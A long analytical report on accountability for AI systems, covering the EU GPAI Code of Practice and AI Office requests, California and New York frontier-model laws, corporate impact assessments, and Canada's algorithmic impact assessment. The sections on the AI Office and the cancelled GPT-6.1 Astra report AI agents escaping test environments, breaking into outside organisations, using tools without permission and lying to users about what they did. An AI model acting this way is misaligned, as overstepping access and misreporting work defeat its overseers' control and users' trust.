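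The item on bias is also one that downstream firms don't automatically receive. This seems backwards, because a firm that builds CV-screening software on someone else's model has the most use for it. The firm can still ask, and under the Transparency Chapter signatories have 14 days, except in unusual circumstances, to provide further information that a downstream firm needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to meet its own legal duties. A careful buyer would therefore ask in writing for any test results by sex, race or age, and keep the answer. However, the provider may withhold trade secrets, and it may not have run such tests.

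The code's record-keeping requirements are much stricter than anything on Hugging Face. Signatories must update the documentation when the model changes, keep old versions until ten years after the model went on the market, and protect the record from accidental alteration. An inspector in 2030 could therefore compare what a company wrote in 2026 with what it wrote later. Providers of free and open-source models are largely exempt unless the model poses systemic risk, and a company that fine-tunes another company's model has to document only its own modification.

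The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and Alibaba, whose open-weight models many other firms build on, are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance by other means. The code also states that adherence to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

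### Who is responsible for risk inside the company

An ordinary model card can be complete without naming anyone who had the power to stop the release. Commitment 8 of the code addresses this omission for the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how lawyers should interpret the commitment and offers companies a checklist.

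Companies must define and allocate four responsibilities. Risk ownership means managing the risk directly. Support and monitoring means helping the owners and checking how they manage it. Oversight is supervision from the top of the company, and assurance is an independent judgement of whether the arrangements are adequate. In a large company, the head of research might own the risk that a new model helps people carry out cyberattacks. A chief risk officer would monitor testing for that risk, a board committee would oversee both executives, and internal auditors would examine the process and report to the board.

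Dividing these duties, like dividing the handling of an invoice between two employees, works only if the people are independent of each other. A head of research whose bonus depends on the launch date should not judge whether the safety tests were good enough.

To help ensure that these responsibilities are carried out in practice, the code has two further measures. The company must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and it must promote a healthy risk culture, in which they take "a reasoned and balanced approach to risk". An inspector can check budgets and access rights, but would struggle to show that a company's culture was unhealthy. The company describes the whole allocation of responsibilities in its safety and security framework, the document that sets out how it handles systemic risk.

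Commitment 8, which requires companies to assign responsibility for systemic risks, is the closest thing in the code to a control, but it mostly leaves out fairness. The safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider whether a model poses other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so they could include discrimination. But they do not have to make anyone responsible for the risk that a model treats job applicants unfairly, as they do for the risk of cyberattacks.

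### The AI Office's first requests

For the first year, the AI Office could not punish providers for ignoring their duties. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

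The evaluation unit is small for the job, with 36 staff according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes supervision before that date as very cooperative. The requests showed that the AI Office now expected companies to have their documentation ready. It asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions. The AI Office also opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for downstream firms, which could matter to a software company that cannot get answers from its supplier.

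The EU asked dozens of companies for information, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

Recent incidents had made security a leading concern. During the summer an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) considered such a statement new in connection with specific incidents.

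OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The AI Office has the legal power to insist on a better answer, which a reader of a Hugging Face card does not. In November the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

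The Commission may have less power than its spokesman suggested. The incidents happened during testing, and the lawyers in Constantin's article argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, also found legal experts doubtful about how far the Commission's powers extend. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could punish a company for documenting a released model poorly but not for running a dangerous experiment on an unreleased one.

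None of the published accounts mention questions about bias. The AI Office had 36 staff and faced a summer of break-ins, so it would understandably start with other topics. But companies deciding where to put their effort will have noticed which parts of the documentation regulators read.

### California and New York

Two American states have passed laws for the same companies. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and may do so as part of a system card. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. The state's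 attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows the Californian law closely and is due to apply from January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

California is ahead of the EU on transparency because its reports and frameworks are public, while most of the information in the EU form is not. Neither set of rules does much for fairness. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that marks down older job applicants at a thousand companies would fall far below that threshold.

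### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, a rare public example of a test result stopping the release of a frontier model. The company had planned to release it in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), and CNA published Reuters' report on it as *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

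Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas, deception and what OpenAI calls scope authorisation. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It would also press on with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even where that might be unsafe. OpenAI cancelled the model even though it was better than the company's earlier models at finishing hard tasks without help.

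OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so it still had a new product to sell when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. After the break-in at Hugging Face, another agent that exceeded its permissions would also have been bad for business. Still, the decision worked as a control should, because someone at OpenAI compared a test result with a standard and cancelled a launch that was weeks away at most.

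It is much less clear that any published document obliged OpenAI to do so. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain referred to company standards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a published policy on when it may release a model. The April 2025 version sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but no minimum standard for honesty towards users or for asking permission.

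The EU code and SB 53 don't set a threshold that models must meet either. OpenAI signed the code's safety chapter, under which companies decide whether a model's systemic risk is acceptable before they go ahead. A deceptive agent might well raise the risk of losing control, but each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. California can hold a large developer to its published framework, but the developer writes that framework itself. On the public evidence, OpenAI was applying an internal standard that it could have set lower.

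The decision also left outsiders little to check. Companies write system cards for models they release, so a cancelled model normally has none, and what people know about the tests comes largely from an interview. Accountability would be firmer if the company published the threshold before the tests and the results afterwards, whatever they were. Companies could do the same for bias. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives BBQ scores but no threshold for holding the model back.

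### Answers to the five questions

| Question | Frontier model under the EU code |
|---|---|
| Who must act? | The provider. For the most advanced models it must also allocate responsibility for systemic risk to particular people or bodies. |
| What must they record? | The items in the form, including any measures against bias in the training data. The form has no place for bias test results. |
| Who decides on the strength of the record? | The provider's own management, before release. Afterwards, downstream firms decide whether to build on the model and the AI Office can restrict it. |
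| Who checks the record? | The AI Office, when it asks for it. Its reported questions have been about security, safety and copyright. |
| What follows if it is missing or wrong? | A formal request, then possibly a fine or withdrawal from the market. The steps reported up to late November 2026 were all requests. |

Checking what providers report is the weakest part of the arrangement. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarised in November, three civil society groups and several researchers pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results and how much computing power a company has used. To check for bias, the AI Office would first have to ask for results, because an inspector can't recalculate anything from a description of how a company filtered its training data.

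## Impact assessments inside a streaming company

Most AI systems never get a system card. A large music service, for example, runs hundreds of models that choose songs, rank search results and detect payment fraud, and outsiders know little about any one of them. A company can carry out an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) to find out whom these models may harm and decide what to do about it. Companies normally keep these assessments private.

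*Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) analyses 107 impact assessments at a large audio-streaming platform and eight interviews with its staff. The paper doesn't name the platform, but it is almost certainly Spotify, where two of the five authors worked and a third had been a director. The company also supported the research. Employees may hold back when their own company interviews them, although much of what these employees reported was unflattering.

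### The form and the people who filled it in

In 2021 the company drew up central requirements for teams that develop algorithmic systems. It trained the teams and assigned them trained representatives, who helped engineers and product managers complete the assessment form. The representatives also reviewed the answers and turned the problems they found into a work plan. This is efficient but weaker than the two-person check on an invoice, because the reviewers helped write the answers.

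The form had more than two dozen questions. Some covered what the system did, what data it used and which other systems it depended on. Teams also had to state whether they had measured unequal outcomes for creators or listeners. If not, they described the tests they needed and when they planned to run them. They also gave the size of gap they would correct (or how they might work that out), the realistic worst case, anything that prevented them from testing, and what they would most want from an outside auditor.

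A team can answer the form's fairness question without measuring anything. The company used the assessments to find systems that needed a closer look, rather than to audit each model's code or output, which would have been a huge job. That is sensible, provided someone follows up when a team answers "not yet tested".

### What the teams worried about

The company trained its teams to look for two kinds of harm that the researcher Kate Crawford distinguished in a 2017 lecture. Harms of allocation deny people opportunities or resources, and harms of representation stereotype or demean them.

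Teams described several ways a recommender could cost musicians money. One system automatically generated compilations only for artists with a minimum number of tracks. Ranking by popularity made newcomers hard for listeners to find. If editors left out a genre, software could repeat the omission. Listeners could also lose out if an error ended a genuine subscriber's account, or if one demographic group ended up paying more than another for the same service.

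Harms of representation included promoting a podcast in a region where people would find it inappropriate, and grouping musicians with others from a genre they did not identify with. A system might also wrongly flag members of a particular group as account abusers. Teams expected some models to work less well in countries where the company had little data, for fans of niche genres, and for people who searched in languages other than English.

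Few of these problems would show up in a standard bias test. The minimum number of tracks has no obvious connection with sex or race, and only someone who knows the system would think of it. This is a good reason to ask the people who build a system what could go wrong. But builders also overlook things, and the assessments did not involve musicians or listeners who might have been harmed. Teams also reported that they could not always see the whole chain of systems behind a recommendation, so they could miss harms that arose later in the chain.

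Ashar and colleagues present these harms as examples. They don't report how many of the 107 assessments mentioned each harm, such as poor service in small markets, or how many teams had tested for it.

### Why teams got stuck

The study sorts the obstacles into three groups: methods, infrastructure and resources.

Teams were unsure how to evaluate a model's fairness. When a model did badly in some part of the world, they struggled to tell whether biased data was the cause. Some systems had to assemble content within 100 milliseconds of a request, which limited the analysis they could run. Teams also lacked baselines for comparison and thresholds for action, and the company was in effect asking them for thresholds that they wanted it to set.

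The infrastructure caused other difficulties. Reorganisations had left teams in charge of old systems they did not fully understand, and the data for a test was often missing or poor. A team might trace a problem to another team's system that supplied its data, but have little influence over when that team would fix it.

Teams often lacked both the time and the engineers to run the tests that the central guidance called for. Even when they had identified a problem themselves, they struggled to put the work ahead of other commitments, especially before the company made it an official priority.

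Employees wanted acceptable thresholds for fairness metrics, dashboards showing results for subsets of users, and an alert when a result passes a threshold. They asked for step-by-step playbooks and for case studies of colleagues who had done this well, including how long it took. Some wanted a specialist researcher to join their team, while others preferred a central team they could consult. Employees were also interested in outside experts. Ashar and colleagues also recommend including this work in goals and performance reviews, because telling people that it was the right thing to do did not always motivate them. Thresholds and time seem the most important of these remedies, since a playbook is of little use to a team without time to follow it.

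The assessments led to formal projects that improved recommendations and search. They also helped teams stop using unnecessary data and add safeguards against promoting content unintentionally. The paper gives no figures for these improvements and acknowledges that assessments do not always lead to solutions.

### Who can hold up a release

At the streaming company, an assessment led to a plan of work, but the study describes no step at which a bad assessment would block a launch. Some other companies have such a step. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, mostly as engineers, product managers or researchers. At companies with established procedures, a product team submits documents such as a risk assessment and fairness metrics before release. Named reviewers approve the product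 at several checkpoints, often alongside the privacy and security reviews. They can require essential changes before release and let slower ones wait. Interviewees said senior leaders read the documents closely enough to notice data that might be cherry-picked.

These reviews were usually voluntary at first. One interviewee recalled "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part, until leaders made the review compulsory.

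Even a compulsory review may not give ethics staff much power. They could measure problems fairly freely, because measuring doesn't delay a launch. But fixes often conflicted with the product team's goals, and the product team normally made the final decision. At a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, one scientist joined a major project three months before launch and learned that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think". In another case, an ethics team wanted to restrict sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product. The product team kept the disputed feature and accepted stricter limits elsewhere. Many interviewees thought product managers should decide, and saw their own job as supplying good information.

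According to Ahlawat and colleagues, ethics staff could persuade the company in three ways: by pointing to a law, by showing that a fix would improve the product for users, or by citing a public scandal that had already alarmed the company. The legal argument worked best. One interviewee said that a single lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can overrule any number of unhappy executives. But a manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get it done when neglecting it carried no legal risk and improving it would badly hurt the product's results. The paper's title refers to the resulting ethics programme, which covers little beyond legal compliance and product quality.

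Companies sometimes set up an ethics committee to approve sensitive uses. Such a committee matters only if product teams need its approval to launch. If it only advises, they can launch despite its objections.

The interviews date from 2023, and more companies have adopted assessments since. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024), a report from the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, draws on consultations with more than 60 companies. The companies typically started an assessment, gathered information about the model, weighed risks and benefits, then chose and tested ways to manage the risks. Many repeated the assessment at several points, such as when a team proposed a product, before launch and after a major change. But the companies had no common approach to escalating high-risk cases for review, and they found it hard to judge whether they had reduced a risk to an acceptable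 level, a problem similar to the streaming teams' missing threshold.

Companies that bought their models also had trouble getting information from suppliers. Some suppliers guarded trade secrets, and sometimes the salesperson couldn't answer technical questions. Berrick notes that a company may scrutinise a well-known supplier less, which is risky if the supplier is well known for reasons other than fairness.

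Newer evidence is mostly about who does AI governance work. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* describes a field that draws on privacy, cybersecurity, IT, ethics, product, marketing, legal and compliance staff. This mix can combine useful knowledge, but somebody still has to be responsible for the decision.

### NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001

Companies that design their own assessments often start from one of two published frameworks. One is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It is voluntary guidance, and companies cannot be certified against it. It groups the work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, responsibilities and culture. "Map" means identifying the risks in a particular use, "measure" means analysing and tracking them, and "manage" means deciding which to act on and doing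 so.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, the policies and routines it uses to run its AI work. These include assessing the consequences of its AI systems for individuals, groups and societies. An outside body can audit the organisation and certify that it meets the standard.

In this hypothetical example, the streaming company requires that people who search in Portuguese find what they want about as often as people who search in English. The company tests 10,000 searches in each language. Listeners play a result after 7,000 of the English searches (70%) and 5,600 of the Portuguese ones (56%). The table traces this requirement through both frameworks. Its last column gives examples of evidence an auditor could reasonably request, since the frameworks leave companies some choice about the form of their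 records.

| Step | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find who is at risk | Map the context of use and the people it affects | Assess consequences for individuals and groups | A dated assessment that names Portuguese speakers |
| Test | Evaluate fairness and bias, and document the results | Document the assessment and keep the results | The test plan, the reason for counting plays, and the 70% and 56% results |
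| Decide | Determine whether development or use should proceed | Have designated management approve the plan for treating risks and accept any that remain | The decision, with a name, a date and reasons |
| Follow up | Monitor the system and be able to switch it off | Run internal audits and correct failures to meet requirements | Later test results and a record of the repair |

An auditor can see from such a trail whether the control failed, for example because the assessment is dated after the launch or nobody signed the decision. But neither framework sets a maximum gap between groups. The company could record that it accepts a difference of 14 percentage points, explain why, and still satisfy the auditor. The auditor could object if the company had set itself a limit of five points and then ignored the result. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore evidence that a company runs a working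 process, but it is little evidence of how fairly the company's products treat people.

Both frameworks are long and general, so a product team needs something simpler to fill in. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) tried to combine them with the EU AI Act in one report. The researchers, all at Nokia Bell Labs, revised the template over five versions with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts. An early user complained that it didn't cover how to evaluate the system once people were using it, so the researchers added a section on evaluation. A compliance expert said her teams found it too complicated to consider risks separately for organisations, individuals, groups and societies. The template was therefore changed to group risks by whether they came from the technology, people's interaction with it or its wider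 effects on society.

The final template has sections on the system's use, risks, mitigations, benefits and governance. A list of 32 statements helps teams fill it in. One calls for error rates and other metrics by age, gender and ethnicity, so it quantifies fairness more directly than the streaming company's questions did. Another calls for approval from an ethics committee or similar body.

The researchers then filled in the template for a real tool that monitors employees' behaviour in meetings, and showed the resulting report to eight practitioners and five compliance experts. These readers rated it broader and more complete than a simpler report with much the same content, and about as easy to use. They gave it their lowest marks for completeness on the EU AI Act.

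This is weak evidence that the template improves assessments. The readers judged one finished report, and nobody tested whether teams with the template find more harms or change their products. The paper also describes the eight practitioners as new participants, but the table of their ages, qualifications and jobs is identical to the one for eight people who had helped with the design. Unless this is just a copying error, some of the people who helped design the template also took part in evaluating it.

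### The streaming assessment and the five questions

| Question | AIA at the streaming company |
|---|---|
| Who must act? | The team that owns the system, under company policy, with help from a trained representative. |
| What must they record? | Possible harms and any tests for unequal outcomes. A team that has not tested describes the tests it needs. |
| Who decides on the strength of the record? | Product teams and their leaders, who decide whether a fix gets time and engineers. |
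| Who checks the record? | The representative who helped to complete it. Some teams wanted outside experts to check as well. |
| What follows if it is missing or wrong? | The study mentions no penalty. A problem that the team does report goes into a plan, where it competes with other work. |

### Why a legal duty may produce only paperwork

If the law is what persuades product teams, legislators could make assessments compulsory, as Canada has for automated decisions in its federal government. *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) examines how such a duty would work in private companies and identifies two purposes. The first is to make developers think about harms while they can still change the design. The second is to create a record that helps hold companies to account and lets policymakers write better rules later.

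Both purposes depend on a company's staff to find the harms and describe them honestly, because regulators don't know how the company built its model. A detailed legal checklist wouldn't remove this dependence, because it would miss harms that nobody outside the company had foreseen, such as those caused by a minimum number of tracks for a compilation. The questions therefore have to be open, which leaves the company a good deal of discretion over its answers.

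Selbst draws on American experience with environmental assessments. The National Environmental Policy Act became law in 1970 with ambitious environmental goals, but the Supreme Court came to treat it as a law about procedure, so an agency can still go ahead with a project once it has properly considered the damage the project will do. Selbst thinks it safest to assume that a duty to assess algorithms would work the same way. A company would have to look for unfairness, but the assessment law itself would not require it to remove what it found.

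Companies also tend to restate legal duties in terms of cost and risk. The sociologist Lauren Edelman documented this in American employers' response to anti-discrimination laws. As Selbst recounts her work, the laws did not make clear what employers had to do, so employers decided for themselves. They set up human resources offices, appointed diversity officers and ran training. Managers talked more about diversity than about discrimination because diversity was easier to justify on business grounds. Many of these measures did little for equality at work, but judges came to accept them as evidence of compliance, so employers in effect helped to define what the law required of them.

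This is symbolic compliance, and impact assessments are prone to it. A company facing a discrimination claim could show the court 107 completed forms, a training programme and a certificate. If most of the forms are marked "not yet tested", the company has done very little about fairness, however impressive the paperwork looks. A judge would learn more by asking which forms had led to product changes.

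The interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that a legal duty can both strengthen ethics work and narrow it. Legal risk was the best way to get a product changed. But one interviewee, whose team had moved from making models more transparent to legal compliance, felt the team was now doing the right thing for the company but not for the people who would use its products. A precise duty, such as an obligation to publish error rates by group, would probably be harder to reduce to a formality than a general duty to consider harms, but it would also miss more of the unusual harms.

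Business language can sometimes help the public. Selbst cites research by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who argued that companies took privacy more seriously once they treated it as a business risk. He also discusses ways to encourage companies to cooperate, including penalties that rise with each offence and a shorter assessment for companies that reuse a design regulators have already accepted. He is doubtful about leaving assessments to private assessors, because they would depend on the companies for income.

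### What the records are good for

Selbst still thinks assessments are worth requiring. A law can't force the good faith that early reflection needs, but the record is useful even if many companies do a mediocre job. If some of them explain honestly which tests they ran and why they rejected others, a regulator learns what it can reasonably demand of the rest. Companies differ, and people inside them disagree. Selbst expects the better companies to develop habits that spread through the industry as professional norms.

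The streaming study partly supports this argument. After 107 assessments, the company knew much better which data, tests and thresholds its teams lacked, and a regulator would need the same knowledge before it could set a sensible limit. Ahlawat and colleagues likewise found ethics teams turning one-off tests into tools that a whole company could use. Written records matter all the more because companies can easily lose the people who do this work. Several of the interviewees were laid off, some before the study began and some after their interviews.

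Regulators need access to these records to learn from them. Selbst doubts that full publication is wise, since companies would resist it and might write less candid assessments, but he suggests that regulators could learn a good deal without it. The streaming company's assessments contain trade secrets and sensitive technical details, so Ashar and colleagues could not share them. Outsiders know about the 107 forms only through a 27-page paper that the company helped to fund.

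## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal departments must assess automated systems before using them to make, or help make, decisions about people, and must publish the results. This duty comes from the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a policy of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees how the government is run. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system in one of four impact levels, and the level determines which safeguards the department must apply.

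### Which systems the directive covers

Officials began drafting the directive in October 2017 and launched it on 4 March 2019. New systems had to comply from April 2020. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists amendments in 2021, 2023 and June 2025.

The directive applies to administrative decisions, meaning official decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a benefit or a visa. It covers any technology that assists or replaces the judgement of a human decision-maker. Software that follows a few fixed rules can qualify, so a department can't avoid an assessment by arguing that its system is not AI. Systems in a test environment are exempt.

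The directive has some large gaps. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency because of the act that governs the agency. It also does not apply to the armed forces. It covers systems that departments developed or bought before April 2020 only if the department later modifies them significantly.

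The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, a senior civil servant, is responsible for the assessment unless the head of the department names someone else. The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when it can still change its plans. It completes the questionnaire again before the system goes live, to check that the answers describe what it built. It publishes this second version on the government's open-data site in English and French. It must then update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions change.

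### The questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the Treasury Board's own department, maintains the questionnaire. The May 2026 version of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department completing it is doing to mitigate that risk.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
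| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Data quality, procedural fairness and privacy | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

Several parts of the assessment address fairness. The project questions cover whether the system serves "equity-denied groups" (groups that face barriers to equal treatment) and whether it affects people with disabilities. Under "algorithm", the department describes how the system uses protected characteristics such as sex or race. The impact questions include effects on equality and dignity, and how well the system performs for clients with different identities. Other questions cover measures to reduce bias in the data and whether the data is representative.

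The answers to these questions count toward the same totals as answers about security classification or who configured the software. Fairness has no separate pass mark, so a department can make up for a poor answer on bias with good answers elsewhere. It could score nothing on consultations and still collect 67 of the 77 mitigation points, or 87%.

A single total can also hide how serious a decision is. The questions on the decision and its impact are worth 60 of the 169 points. A system with the worst possible answers to all of them and no other risks would score 36%, which is only a "moderate" impact. Few real systems would have such uneven scores, but a simple program that uses little data to make very consequential decisions could score lower than it should. The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment avoids this problem by having no total score.

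Apart from the questionnaire, the directive requires every department to develop processes for testing its data and model for unintended bias before launch. It doesn't specify a fairness measure or the largest acceptable gap between groups.

### What each level triggers

Level I (scores up to 25%) means little or no impact, usually brief and reversible. Level II (26% to 50%) means moderate impact, Level III (51% to 75%) means high impact, and Level IV (76% and above) means very high impact, with effects that are often irreversible.

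The table below follows the draft in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The final amendments of June 2025 may differ in detail.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one qualified expert | At least one qualified expert | At least two qualified experts |
| Gender-based Analysis Plus | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
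| Final decision | The system may make it | The system may make it | A person must make it | A person must make it |
| Explanation | A general one, published online | Also an individual one with every refusal | Also an individual one with every refusal | Also an individual one with every refusal |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

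The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* had much the same rules on peer review and human decisions. It required no specific approval at Levels I and II. It also let a department publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting an expert, an option that the draft removed.

The peer reviewers can come from a university, a non-profit, a contractor or another part of government. The department has to publish their review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes live. The draft extended the review to the impact assessment and its supporting documents. This matters because an expert who sees only the model can't tell whether the department answered the questionnaire correctly.

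Gender-based Analysis Plus is the Canadian government's method for working out how a policy will affect different groups. Under the draft, departments use it to consider how the system, its data and the final decision affect those groups, preferably with figures broken down by gender and other factors such as age, disability and race. Departments that don't have the figures identify what is missing, so they can complete the analysis without measuring anything.

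### A cliff at 62 points

A department can lower its score through mitigation, but only if it reaches 80% of the available mitigation points. That is 61.6 points, or 62 in practice. If R is the raw risk score and M the mitigation score, then:

current score = R, if M is below 61.6

current score = 0.85 × R, if M is 61.6 or more

Suppose a department builds a system to decide benefit claims, and its raw score is 90. The table shows the result with 61 and with 62 mitigation points.

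| | 61 mitigation points | 62 mitigation points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the mitigation maximum | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| Deduction from the raw score | None | 13.5 points |
| Current score | 90 | 76.5 |
| Share of the risk maximum | 53% | 45% |
| Level | III | II |

With one more point, the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision or its head to approve the system. The deduction can change the level of any system whose raw score is just above a boundary (roughly 44 to 49, 86 to 99, or 129 to 149 points). For example, a system with a raw score of 48 falls from Level II to Level I, where the directive does not require peer review or Gender-based Analysis Plus. A department can therefore avoid having to analyse effects on different groups partly by scoring well on privacy and audit trails.

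The deduction is reasonable in principle, because a department that checks its data, logs its decisions and offers a quick appeal makes errors less likely and easier to correct, and lighter rules give departments a reason to do these things. But the incentive is poorly designed, because a department gains nothing by raising its mitigation score from 20 points to 61, or from 62 to 77. Any scale with levels has boundaries where one point makes a difference, but the 80% rule adds a second kind of boundary, at a threshold known to the people who fill in the form.

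Good mitigation also doesn't change what is at stake. Someone who wrongly loses a benefit still can't pay the rent, however well the department documented its data. It would be safer to set the level by the raw score alone and require mitigation at every level. The guidance already treats the safeguards that a level triggers in this way. Carrying them out does not lower the level, which changes only if the department completes a new assessment.

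### Unknown answers score lowest

The guidance tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is prudent for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but imprudent for risk questions, where the lowest score means the least risk. If the department with a raw score of 90 did not know the answers to questions worth six of those points, its score would be 84, or 49.7%, and its system would be at Level II without any mitigation.

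This might be harmless in the first assessment, when the department has yet to choose its data or algorithm, but by the second it should know the answers. The guidance gives the same instruction for both, so a department that bought a system from a secretive supplier could get a lower risk score than one that had investigated its own system thoroughly. Departments must be ready to provide documentary evidence on request, which discourages invented answers but does little when a department doesn't know the answer. A more cautious rule would give unknown risks the highest score until the department finds out.

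### The assessment of a visa system

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada uses a model to sort temporary resident visa applications from people outside the country. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) examined the department's published assessment, which puts the system at Level II.

The model sorts applications by complexity and approves eligibility for some routine applications, but it can't refuse anyone. An officer still checks whether each applicant found eligible is admissible to Canada under separate rules, and can reassess eligibility if something looks wrong. Officers decide all the other cases themselves. To avoid influencing their judgement, the department does not tell them which rules the model used or what the result was.

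Because of these limits, the assessment rates the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". It also describes the model as easy to interpret. It lists tests for bias, a Gender-based Analysis Plus, audit trails and logs of officers' overrides, and states that the department consulted academics, immigration lawyers and the federal privacy commissioner's office. But it repeatedly notes that many of the underlying documents are not public. Only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long written answer, so readers mostly see that the department ticked "yes" to a safeguard, such as a process for testing the model for bias, but not the results.

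The peer review by the National Research Council, a federal research agency, is more informative. It reported that the model is a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. Refusals were a relatively small share of past decisions, so the developers left some approvals out of the training data to keep them from dominating. The reviewers praised the approach as "excellent, simple and clear" and endorsed retraining the model every three months. They also suggested trying more complex methods, such as neural networks. The immigration department replied that it preferred decision trees because they were easier to explain.

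The public can therefore read an expert's recommendation and the department's reason for not following it, which is more than most companies disclose. However, the review mainly covered how the department built the model and did not assess how officers make decisions. The reviewers also work for the same government, which the directive allows.

A model that never refuses anyone can still treat groups unequally, because it decides who gets an answer quickly. Suppose cases the model finds eligible take 20 days and cases left to officers take 100. If the model finds 60% of applicants from country A eligible and 20% from country B, the average wait is 52 days for A and 84 for B. Some of the difference may be justified, since applications from country B may be more complex. A fairer comparison would include only people who eventually got a visa, and compare the share from each country that the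 model had found eligible. This is the equal opportunity measure from the loan example, and the department has the records to calculate it.

### What applicants see

Das and colleagues then compared the official documents with what applicants wrote about the visa process on Reddit. In September 2025 they collected 3,227 posts from five forums about immigration to Canada. They used software to group the posts by topic into 42 clusters and kept the three that were specifically about temporary resident visas, which contained about 5% of the posts. They read and coded these posts by hand, looking for experiences that the official documents did not cover.

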